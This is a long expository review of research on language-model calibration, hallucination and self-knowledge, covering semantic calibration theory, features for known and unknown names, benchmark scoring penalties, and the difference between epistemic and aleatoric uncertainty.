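These experiments didn't show why a model that learns to predict tokens should be calibrated about whole answers. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability it assigns to any one of these strings depends partly on how it tends to phrase things, so that probability is a poor measure of its confidence that the answer is Paris.

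Nakkiran and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning. They sample 50 answers to a question and reduce each to a short form, such as "Paris". For trivia, a second language model decides which short forms mean the same thing. Semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely group:

c(x) = max over k of Pr[ B(x, z) = k ]

Here x is the question, z is an answer drawn from the model, and B assigns each answer to a group k. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the estimated semantic confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise for every other level of confidence.

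An observer works out this number from repeated answers, and it doesn't appear in the model's output. The argument for self-knowledge is about what a model has to represent for the number to match the model's accuracy.

### An easy reduction in loss

Suppose that across all questions where a model has 70% semantic confidence, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model is overconfident, and it could lower its loss with a simple adjustment. On each of these questions, it reduces the probability of every wording of that answer by the same proportion, so that their total falls from 70% to 60%. It then raises the probabilities of all other answers proportionally, so that their total rises from 30% to 40%.

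| Answer in the text | How often | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's top answer | 60% | ln(0.7/0.6) = +0.154 |
| Any other answer | 40% | ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.288 |
| Average | | −0.023 |

The adjustment raises the model's loss whenever its top answer is right, but lowers its loss on average. Average loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, so cutting the confidence further, to 50%, would leave the loss only 0.002 below where it was before the adjustment.

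The same holds at any level of confidence. Let c be the model's confidence and a its accuracy, and suppose it multiplies the odds of its top answer by eᵗ. Its average loss then changes by

Δ(t) = ln(1 − c + c·eᵗ) − a·t

At t = 0, where the model's probabilities are unchanged, the slope of this curve is c − a. The curve is bowl-shaped, so t = 0 is its lowest point only if c = a. Otherwise, the model can reduce its loss by moving its confidence toward its accuracy.

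Nakkiran and colleagues formalize this. They call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of this kind, chosen separately for each level of confidence, lowers its average loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if it is locally loss-optimal on them. They also prove, more generally, that a model is close to calibrated if and only if these adjustments could lower its loss only slightly.

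The theorem applies to any way of grouping answers, including pointless ones like sorting them by first letter, so it can't by itself explain why models should be calibrated about meanings. It also doesn't establish that any real model is locally loss-optimal.

Log-loss rewards discrimination as well as calibration, and discrimination matters more for self-knowledge. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on two equally common kinds of question, but is right 90% of the time about capitals and 50% of the time about rivers. It is perfectly calibrated over the two kinds together. But if it can tell them apart, it can lower its average loss by 0.10 by changing its confidence to 90% on capitals and 50% on rivers. That reduction is more than four times the one in the earlier example.

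Nakkiran and colleagues also argue that a model should be calibrated on each of two datasets separately if it can easily recognize which one a question comes from. In principle, the same reasoning applies to any easily detected difference between questions that affects the model's accuracy, such as how familiar a name is. This is probably the best reason to think that prediction teaches a model about its own ignorance, not just its average performance.

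### Predicting an answer before writing it

A model produces one token at a time, so it can't directly adjust the probability of giving an answer that names Paris. Suppose it starts half its answers with "It's" and half with "The". It names Paris in 90% of the answers that start with "It's" and 50% of those that start with "The", or 70% overall. To lower the total to 60% by the adjustment described above, it has to start with "It's" about 45% of the time and name Paris less often after either opening (85% of the time after "It's" and 39% after "The").

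The first of these changes comes before the model has written anything. It requires the model's processing to already represent its 70% confidence and the fact that an answer starting with "It's" is more likely to end in Paris. The model therefore has to predict its own answer, which need not be correct.

Suppose a model has access, at each point in its answer, to the probability that it will end up giving its top answer. In a second theorem, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small additional circuit can then compute the adjusted probability of every next token. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, but the theorem doesn't show that training would produce it.

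To connect the theorems to real models, they assume that training finds any reduction in loss that is easy for the model to learn. This leads to their main claim, that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. The parts of the argument have different standing:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its confidence lowers its loss | Proved, for any way of grouping answers |
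| A model that can predict its own answers needs only a small circuit to make these adjustments | Proved |
| Training finds every reduction in loss that is easy to learn | Assumed, with partial support from theorems about simpler settings |
| A base model is calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own answers | Conjectured, with support from experiments |

The assumption about training is fairly modest, because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor. It may also explain why language models differ from image classifiers, which are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers of language models watch the loss on text outside the training set and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about the number of errors, so they often keep training after the loss on images outside the training set starts to rise.

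According to this argument, a model that predicts its own answers will be calibrated. But a model might be calibrated for some other reason, so calibration alone doesn't prove that it predicts its own answers.

### Tests on 650 combinations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the claim in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning, and included five worked examples in that style. The models answered every question 50 times.

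Fifty samples give only a rough estimate of confidence when a model's probability is spread thinly over many answers. If it were spread evenly over 365 birthdays, there would be a 97% chance that some date came up at least twice in 50 answers. The measured confidence would then be at least 4%, although no date had a probability above 0.3%. This error matters less at higher levels of confidence.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. Calibration didn't improve with size or accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. If the theory is right, a small model can be calibrated because it only needs to predict its own answers, which may be easy to predict even when they are wrong.

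Post-trained models were often overconfident. To see which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter base model from Mistral with two further-trained versions of it. The base model and a version trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version with further training on preferences between replies was much worse. Imitation training uses log-loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to do much harm. Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract of their conference version that instruction-tuning procedures in general break calibration, whereas in the earlier abstract they blamed reinforcement learning.

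A reward for right answers can easily make a model overconfident. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. If it gives them in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time and earns more reward, but an observer who judged its confidence by how often it gives that answer would measure 100%.

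Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily destroy a model's information about how much it knows. Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant trained this way seemed badly miscalibrated, but that raising its temperature, a setting that spreads its probability more evenly, largely corrected this. The same temperature worked on three different tests, but the researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that this adjustment wouldn't repair.

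Step-by-step reasoning also made models miscalibrated in mathematics, even base models, but it made them underconfident. Suppose a model writes 50 solutions to a problem, and 30 reach the right answer while the other 20 go wrong in different ways. Its semantic confidence is 60%, but on problems like this its most common answer is almost always right. The same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they had to answer immediately. Before working through a hard problem, a model usually can't predict what it will conclude, so it can't make the adjustment that would correct its confidence.

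The most direct test used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. Nakkiran and colleagues trained adapters on five Qwen base models to predict, straight after the question, the distribution of final answers that the original model would produce. The original model tended to be well calibrated where an adapter learned this well, and poorly calibrated where it didn't. Adapters learned it badly when the model used step-by-step reasoning, and also when the smallest model answered in sentences, which is an exception to the finding that size doesn't matter.

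This method needs no correct answers to predict whether a model will be calibrated. But the comparison has only 15 data points, all from grade-school mathematics, so it doesn't show how well the method works for factual questions. Training an adapter also shows only that the model contains enough information to predict its own answers, not that it made the prediction while answering.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

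If prediction teaches a model to estimate what it knows, base models should contain traces of that estimate before anyone trains them to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues found such traces in Gemma 2, where one feature responds to unknown names and another responds to known names.

The researchers had the base model complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active on one group and not on the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

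Such features would plausibly lower a model's loss. The text after a familiar name is likely to contain particular facts that the model can predict, but when the name is unfamiliar, the model does better to spread its probability over many possibilities.

Post-training seems to have given the features a new use, because changing them in the chat model changes which questions it declines to answer. The chat model normally declines a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the known-name feature, it invented an answer. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name feature, it refused much less often.

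The features also affect how the model looks up facts. Certain components, called attention heads, carry facts from the position of a name to the place where the model writes its answer. They attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, and amplifying the unknown-name feature weakens their attention even to known names.

The features had less influence when Ferrando and colleagues asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew someone. The model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and amplifying the features shifted its answers only slightly.

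The unknown-name feature has little effect on refusals at its ordinary values, but testing a single feature may be too narrow. Che and Li also tested the difference between a model's average internal state on unknown names and on known ones, which can combine the effects of many features. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this difference from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name had a strong effect on refusals, but copying it in the other direction had little effect. In Gemma 2, removing the signal had more effect than adding it. A signal of unfamiliarity can therefore influence refusals at its natural strength, but how it does so varies between models.

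Such experiments may partly control refusal in general. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to ignorance with refusals of harmful requests. It concludes that both start from a shared commitment to refuse, and that features specific to each kind emerge sharply only in the final layers. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering can suppress abstention as easily as it can induce it.

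### A guess about what the model will know

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how such features interact in the assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. Features that promote refusal appeared to be active by default in any conversation with a user. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features, which suppress the refusal and let the model answer "basketball". When the researchers activated the features that suppress refusal for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

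This arrangement partly serves the purpose of a failed database search, since the model declines unless something indicates that it knows the answer. But a familiar name alone may be enough to indicate this. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the features that suppress refusals, and when the researchers strongly inhibited those features, the model declined to answer. As in the default-refusal experiments, the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the explanation.

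Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that this work also found that the mechanism for recognizing a name appears to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. Lindsey concludes that a model can answer questions about its own knowledge without introspecting on its internal states. It may instead have a separate circuit that models what it is likely to know.

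This is compatible with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that the features affect attention, because a signal can influence a search for facts without depending on whether the search succeeds. A librarian who recognizes an author's name might expect the library to have a certain book and start looking for it before knowing whether it is there.

This kind of prediction still counts as an estimate of the model's own knowledge if it tracks what the model has learned, although it fails in cases like the Karpathy example. Lindsey reserves "introspection" for access to internal states and would call this self-modelling.

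Ferrando and colleagues also found a signal more specific to the question being asked. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they looked at activity just before the model began its answer, excluding questions it declined. One feature separated answers that would be right from those that would be wrong with a score of 0.73, which is well short of reliable. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases about things nobody has disclosed or found out, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The model may therefore use one representation both for facts that a text describes as unknown and for answers it is unlikely to get right.

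### Averages and familiar questions

Semantic calibration holds only on average, and a calibrated model can get nearly all rare facts wrong as long as it has low confidence in those answers. The theory also covers only the model's confidence in its most likely answer. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect every probability in the distribution to be accurate, because that would require a model to learn far too many adjustments.

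They expect calibration only on questions that resemble the training text. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) forecasts on trivia alone, the forecasts had a discrimination score of 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on Lambada, a test where the model must supply the last word of a passage. The forecasts were low for almost all Lambada passages, including those the model completed correctly. Adding Lambada passages to the training raised the score to 0.85. The model evidently contained information about its success on Lambada that it hadn't learned to use from trivia.

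Requests for random answers are another unusual case. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, point out that a model asked for a random city or number tends to choose from a narrow set of favourites. This is a different sense of calibration, in which the model's probabilities should match a distribution the user has in mind. They say that ordinary training doesn't reward it, but they improved it in 12 models with further training. A model can therefore have well-calibrated confidence in its factual answers and still be bad at producing random ones.

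A more serious difficulty is that log-loss measures how well a model predicts text, and text can be wrong. Suppose that 90% of the passages that answer some question repeat a popular misconception. A model that minimizes log-loss on these passages gives the misconception a probability of 90%. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory doesn't predict calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues did find large models well calibrated on it when the prompt listed the possible answers, so misconceptions don't always mislead a model. But they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish the truth from what people say.

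## The case that learning to predict text teaches guessing

Mistakes in the training text account for some of a model's errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would invent facts even if all its training text were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. But text about people often gives their birthdays, so a model that predicts such text well will produce dates anyway. Kalai and colleagues think the guessing persists through post-training because developers compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

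### Turning a model of text into a judge of statements

Their proof uses the fact that any language model can also serve as a classifier of statements. Someone looks up the probability that the model gives a statement, and counts the statement as valid if that probability is above a cutoff and as an error if it isn't. The test for this classifier consists half of true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half of plausible errors, all equally likely. Kalai and colleagues prove that

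err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and the cutoff is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in the training text.

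The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error. Each plausible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the classifier accepts one only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test.

It can also go wrong by rejecting valid statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also puts 30% of its own probability on statements below the cutoff. Each valid statement below the cutoff gets at most 1/|E|, so if valid statements are few compared with errors, they account for very little of that 30%. Nearly all of it therefore goes to errors, which is again about twice the 15% of the test that was misclassified.

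Training on log-loss tends to make δ small, for much the same reason that it tends to match a model's confidence to its accuracy.

A version of the theorem for answers to questions has the same form. Suppose the questions are about the birthdays of people the model has never read about, and that texts about such people always give a date. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, and Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid along with the right date. Three models would then compare as follows:

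| What the model does | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Puts 90% on one arbitrary date | 0.90 | 10% | 99.7% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 1 | None | 0% |

Overconfidence lowers the bound for the model that favours one date, but that model is wrong just as often as the one that spreads its probability evenly. The model that always abstains makes no errors, but it counts as badly miscalibrated because it outputs "I don't know" where the text has a date.

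### Facts that appear once

To estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training text has only ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and one each gives the birthdays of Ada Holm and Ben Ruiz, two invented people. A statement removed at random has a 2 in 10 chance of being about a person the other nine don't mention. So an eleventh statement from the same source would have a roughly 20% chance of being about someone new. The estimate is the share of statements whose subject appears exactly once.

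Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, so suppose there are 100 million, of which 20 million are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If people ask about birthdays with the same frequencies as in the text, about a fifth of their questions will be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. If the model always answers with a date, it will get nearly all of these wrong, for an overall error rate of about 20%.

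The theorem subtracts some corrections from this figure:

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of statements about people who appear once, and N is the number of statements. With 99% probability, a perfectly calibrated model in this example has an error rate of at least 18%. With one million statements and the same share, this minimum falls to about 8%, because the estimate is less certain.

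The theorem allows a model to get the once-seen birthdays right. In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that remembers every date it has seen, including Ada Holm's. It makes errors only about people whose birthdays it hasn't seen, and its error rate is still about 20%. A real model may fail to remember a date it saw once, and would then do worse.

The result applies only to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. A model can often guess a person's nationality from their name. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a regularity assumption about the facts, an earlier version of the bound gives no information once the training text is large enough. The theorem also gives only a minimum. Texts usually mention a published article several times, so few references should appear just once, yet language models have often invented references. Kalai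 and colleagues suggest that the models may represent such facts poorly. They also give an example in which no fact is missing. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps because it processes text in tokens of several letters.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship with models that choose each word based only on the previous one. Each model learned from 10,000 facts about films, such as who starred in one together and who directed it. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. A figure below 100% is consistent with the theorem because the models also became less calibrated.

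Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples, which concentrated probability on facts the models had learned well. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and it also worked in most of their tests on fine-tuned language models. Their results support the claim that a model can trade calibration for fewer errors, though the simplest models they tested are very unlike a modern assistant.

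### Tests that reward guessing

DeepSeek-V3 was already an assistant when it gave three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so a theorem about base models can't fully explain its answers. Kalai and colleagues say that post-training should remove such guesses, but that developers evaluate models with tests that reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, the same as "I don't know", any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses a date for 1,000 people whose birthdays it doesn't know will get about three right and outscore a model that always answers "I don't know".

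Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave very little.

They suggest subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c)L

This is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner therefore sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

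L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one with a 70% chance has −0.2. (Kalai and colleagues misprint the penalty as 2 in their 2025 preprint, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67% confidence.)

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them and a 50% chance on the other 60. On average, its results would be:

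| What the model answers | Right | Wrong | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 66 | 34 | 66 | −36 |
| Only the 40 it is likely to get right | 36 | 4 | 36 | 24 |

To gain from the penalty, the model has to tell the two groups of questions apart. If it abstained on 60 questions at random, it would get about 26 right and 14 wrong, for a score of about −14.

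The way a test is scored can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it made more than three times as many errors.

When both models were told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the questions right and 76.7% wrong, slightly better than o4-mini. These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini had been abstaining on questions it was less likely to get right. When it was free to abstain, about 43% of its answers were right. Telling it not to abstain added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so it got only about 9% of the additional questions right. The comparison is approximate, because the new instructions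 may also have changed some of its other answers, but abstaining at random would not produce such a large difference.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want tests to include their scoring rules for errors, so that a model can guess when a wrong answer does no harm and abstain when the penalty is high. In early 2026 they tried this approach, which they call an open rubric, on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using rewards for abstaining that are equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At the two highest penalties, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

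They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the question included no scoring rule, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. But with one point off for each error, it raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

A rise in abstention alone doesn't show that a model's abstentions depend on its confidence. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on questions that stated a threshold of 75%. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it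 should have increased it.

In another experiment, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold. Since these models failed to apply the rule even when they didn't have to estimate their own confidence, a lack of self-knowledge can't fully explain their poor scores. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold.

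### Whether calibrated guessing marks a boundary

Kalai and colleagues accept that a system can avoid hallucinating entirely. Their preprint describes one that has a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. They also hold that post-training could in principle reduce a language model's errors to zero. But their theorem rules out a model that makes no errors about patternless facts yet gives dates as often as the training text does.

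Kalai and colleagues do not claim that a model has to be large or accurate to recognize its limits. In OpenAI's summary of their work, they give the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so when asked a question in that language. A model that knows some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, which is harder.

Calibration is part of their argument, so they can accept much of what Nakkiran and colleagues claim about semantic calibration, but the two groups mean different things by calibration. An assistant that always says "I don't know" about unfamiliar people is miscalibrated as a predictor of text, but it could still correctly reply "1 in 365" if someone asked how likely its best guess at a birthday was to be right. So even if a model without hallucinations must be poorly calibrated, as they say, it need not be mistaken about what it knows.

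The disagreement is about whether a model that guesses with well-calibrated probabilities represents the boundary of its knowledge. The calibrated model in the supplement looks like good evidence that it does. When it gives a date for someone whose birthday it has seen, the date is always right, and for everyone else it spreads its guesses evenly over all 365 days. Anyone who could read these probabilities could sort the two groups perfectly.

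The theorem's weak test of calibration doesn't require such a difference, but log-loss favours it, because a model that has learned Einstein's birthday incurs almost no loss when the text gives the date.

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that the model has only learned how likely each date is to come next. When it produces "3 July" for Kalai, the date looks the same as one it has learned. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text wouldn't necessarily help, because those admissions are about what the writer knows. Someone who writes an obituary usually knows the date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will supply a date whether or not it has learned the right one. In the supplement's model, the chance of "I don't know" for any question exactly matches the training text, even when the model has never seen the answer. The model has perfect information about which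 birthdays it has seen, but its rate of abstention doesn't depend on that information.

This is a good argument that prediction alone doesn't teach a model to *say* what it doesn't know. It is a weaker argument that the model doesn't represent what it doesn't know, since post-training could teach it to use the existing difference in its probabilities to decide when to say "I don't know". GPT-5-mini's results suggest that something like this is possible, though they don't show which signal the model uses.

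### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

Most language models learn from text that includes conversations with AI assistants, so it is hard to tell whether an admission of ignorance comes from prediction alone. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, avoided this problem by training a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used until the early 20th century. They trained it on 1.56 billion tokens and did no post-training.

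To measure how familiar the model found a statement, they used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log-loss per token. A perplexity of 31 means that the model predicts the text about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 31 tokens each time. They compared three groups of 92 statements:

| Kind of statement | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | The general Huo Qubing marches from Longxi | 31.3 |
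| Invented events | The general Li Jing is sent to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
| Real events with an invented detail | The poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 |

The complete statements about real events appeared at most once in the training text, so the model hadn't memorized them through repetition. Chen and colleagues conclude that it had learned which people and events belong together.

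To measure expressed uncertainty, they generated 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". These appeared in 8.3% of the continuations for familiar questions and only 3.5% for unfamiliar ones, probably because officials in the old texts often begin with the polite formula "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in detail. The model learned to use the formula where these officials would, mostly on familiar subjects.

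Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones, the largest with 1.56 billion parameters. Including their own model, six of the eight had significantly higher perplexity on invented history than on real history. The exceptions were the two smallest Japanese models. None of the eight expressed significantly more uncertainty about unfamiliar questions. The largest GPT-2 model continued an unfinished sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people". Chen and colleagues conclude that saying "I don't know" doesn't emerge from language modelling and requires explicit training.

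The evidence for this is fairly thin. Counting keywords misses doubt expressed in other words and counts a minister's polite phrases as doubt. The difference between 8.3% and 3.5% comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, which aren't independent, and Chen and colleagues call it only suggestive. They also report that the model's internal separation of real from invented events grew during training while its expressed uncertainty didn't, but they tracked this with only three statements per group. The test of expressed uncertainty in the Japanese models used just five familiar and five unfamiliar questions.

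All eight models are also tiny by current standards. Kadavath and colleagues found that a base model with 52 billion parameters could judge its own answers fairly well when the prompt included worked examples. This suggests that the conclusion is too broad if it covers every way of expressing uncertainty.

The perplexity results have a different weakness, which is that Chen and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on the statements they gave it, not on its answers. High perplexity may mean only that a phrase is unusual. For example, "the art of flying" would be an unusual thing to present to an emperor whether or not the model knew anything about Su Shi. And every word of a question about Kalai's birthday could be predictable to a model that doesn't know the date.

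Even if larger and better experiments confirmed that base models never express ignorance appropriately, the models might still represent it. A base model's words are predictions of what a text will contain, so they may not express what the model represents. An interpreter translating a confident speaker likewise uses confident words, whatever the interpreter believes. Chen and colleagues accept that their model has an internal signal, but claim that nothing in its training connects the signal to the words.

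This reply could excuse any failure, so its defenders need independent evidence that the signal exists and that the model can use it. Chen and colleagues cite one relevant experiment, in which Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. Its stated confidence remained moderately calibrated on questions that differed from those used in fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues took this to mean that the base model already contained information about its own uncertainty and that fine-tuning taught it to express that information.

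## Whether a predictor can tell chance from its own ignorance

A model whose confidence is accurate can give a probability of 50% for two different reasons. It should give 50% for a fair coin landing heads, where there is nothing more to learn. It should also give 50% for the 2,506th digit of π being odd, provided it never learned the digit and can't calculate it. But that digit is fixed and can be looked up, so in this case the 50% reflects a gap in the model's knowledge.

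Researchers call uncertainty due to chance aleatoric and uncertainty due to missing knowledge epistemic. The difference affects what a model should do next, since a search would answer the question about the digit but not the one about the coin. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks at an X-ray and puts the chance that the patient needs a cast at 50%. The scan itself may be ambiguous, or it may be clear but the model can't read it.

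One can describe the difference as second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about the right probability. For the coin, a well-informed model assigns all its weight to 50% as the right probability. For the digit, it splits its weight equally between 0% and 100%. Both average to 50%, so a single probability can't distinguish the two cases.

### Why the usual losses don't reward the distinction

Log-loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that gives 50% has a loss of 0.69 on both the coin and the digit. It is also well calibrated on both, because about half of all coin flips land heads and about half of the digits it never learned are odd.

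In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) show that a perfectly calibrated model's average loss is the sum of a part due to chance and a part due to ignorance. If half of the questions are about coins and half are about digits the model hasn't learned, each part is about 0.35, and the total is about 0.69. The total would be the same if every question were about a coin, so you can't tell from it how much the model could still learn.

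Some researchers have tried to solve this by having a model output a distribution over possible probabilities, and by designing losses to make that distribution reflect the model's actual uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that the proposed losses don't work. One proposal averages the ordinary loss over the probabilities in the distribution. Suppose a model's evidence leaves two equally likely possibilities, that a coin lands heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. If the model outputs both with equal weight, its loss is the average of −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.2, which is 0.92. If it instead puts all its weight on 50%, its loss is only 0.69. For the digit of π, a distribution that reflected the model's uncertainty would have an infinite loss, because half of its weight would be on a probability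 of zero for the right answer.

A model that minimizes this loss always assigns complete certainty to its probability estimate. It assigns the same certainty to a 50% chance of heads after 5 heads in 10 tosses as after 50,000 heads in 100,000 tosses.

Other proposals penalize reports that are far from a flat distribution, in which every probability is equally likely. The reported uncertainty then depends largely on how strong the researcher makes the penalty. Bengs and colleagues simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (a flat distribution). The best report had an uncertainty of 0.0 with a very weak penalty, 4.9 with a penalty of 0.1 and 8.2 with a penalty of 10. Bengs and colleagues also prove that too weak a penalty keeps uncertainty from shrinking as data accumulate, and that too strong a one keeps the report from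 ever settling on the true probability.

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same three researchers ask whether any other loss could work. The basic obstacle takes only a line of algebra. Let R be the model's report about the probabilities, L the loss, and q the average probability of "yes" according to the model's actual beliefs. The loss it should expect is

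q · L(R, yes) + (1 − q) · L(R, no)

The expected loss depends only on the average q, which is 0.5 for both the coin and the digit, so any R has the same expected loss in both cases. A loss that made "I'm sure it's 50%" the best report about the coin would also make it the best report about the digit.

In their January 2023 preprint, Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that under certain conditions an honest report sometimes isn't even among the best ones. This claim appears too strong. Scoring yes-or-no questions by the squared gap between q and the answer meets their first set of conditions, and an honest report then always ties for best. But it ties with every dishonest report that has the same average, so this scoring still doesn't favor honesty.

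They attribute the failure to the fact that the predictor's report is about probabilities, while the data contain only outcomes. They conclude that learning about one's own ignorance requires a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which probabilities are likely.

### Predicting two answers to the same question

Another solution, from *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), is to train the model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. A pair is two tosses of the coin or, for the digit, answers from two people who know it. The table adds the coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and counts heads and "odd" as "yes".

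| Question | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Coin with an unknown bias | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% | 0.09 |
| Unlearned digit | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

The covariance is the probability of two yeses minus what it would be if the answers were unrelated:

P(yes, yes) − P(yes)²

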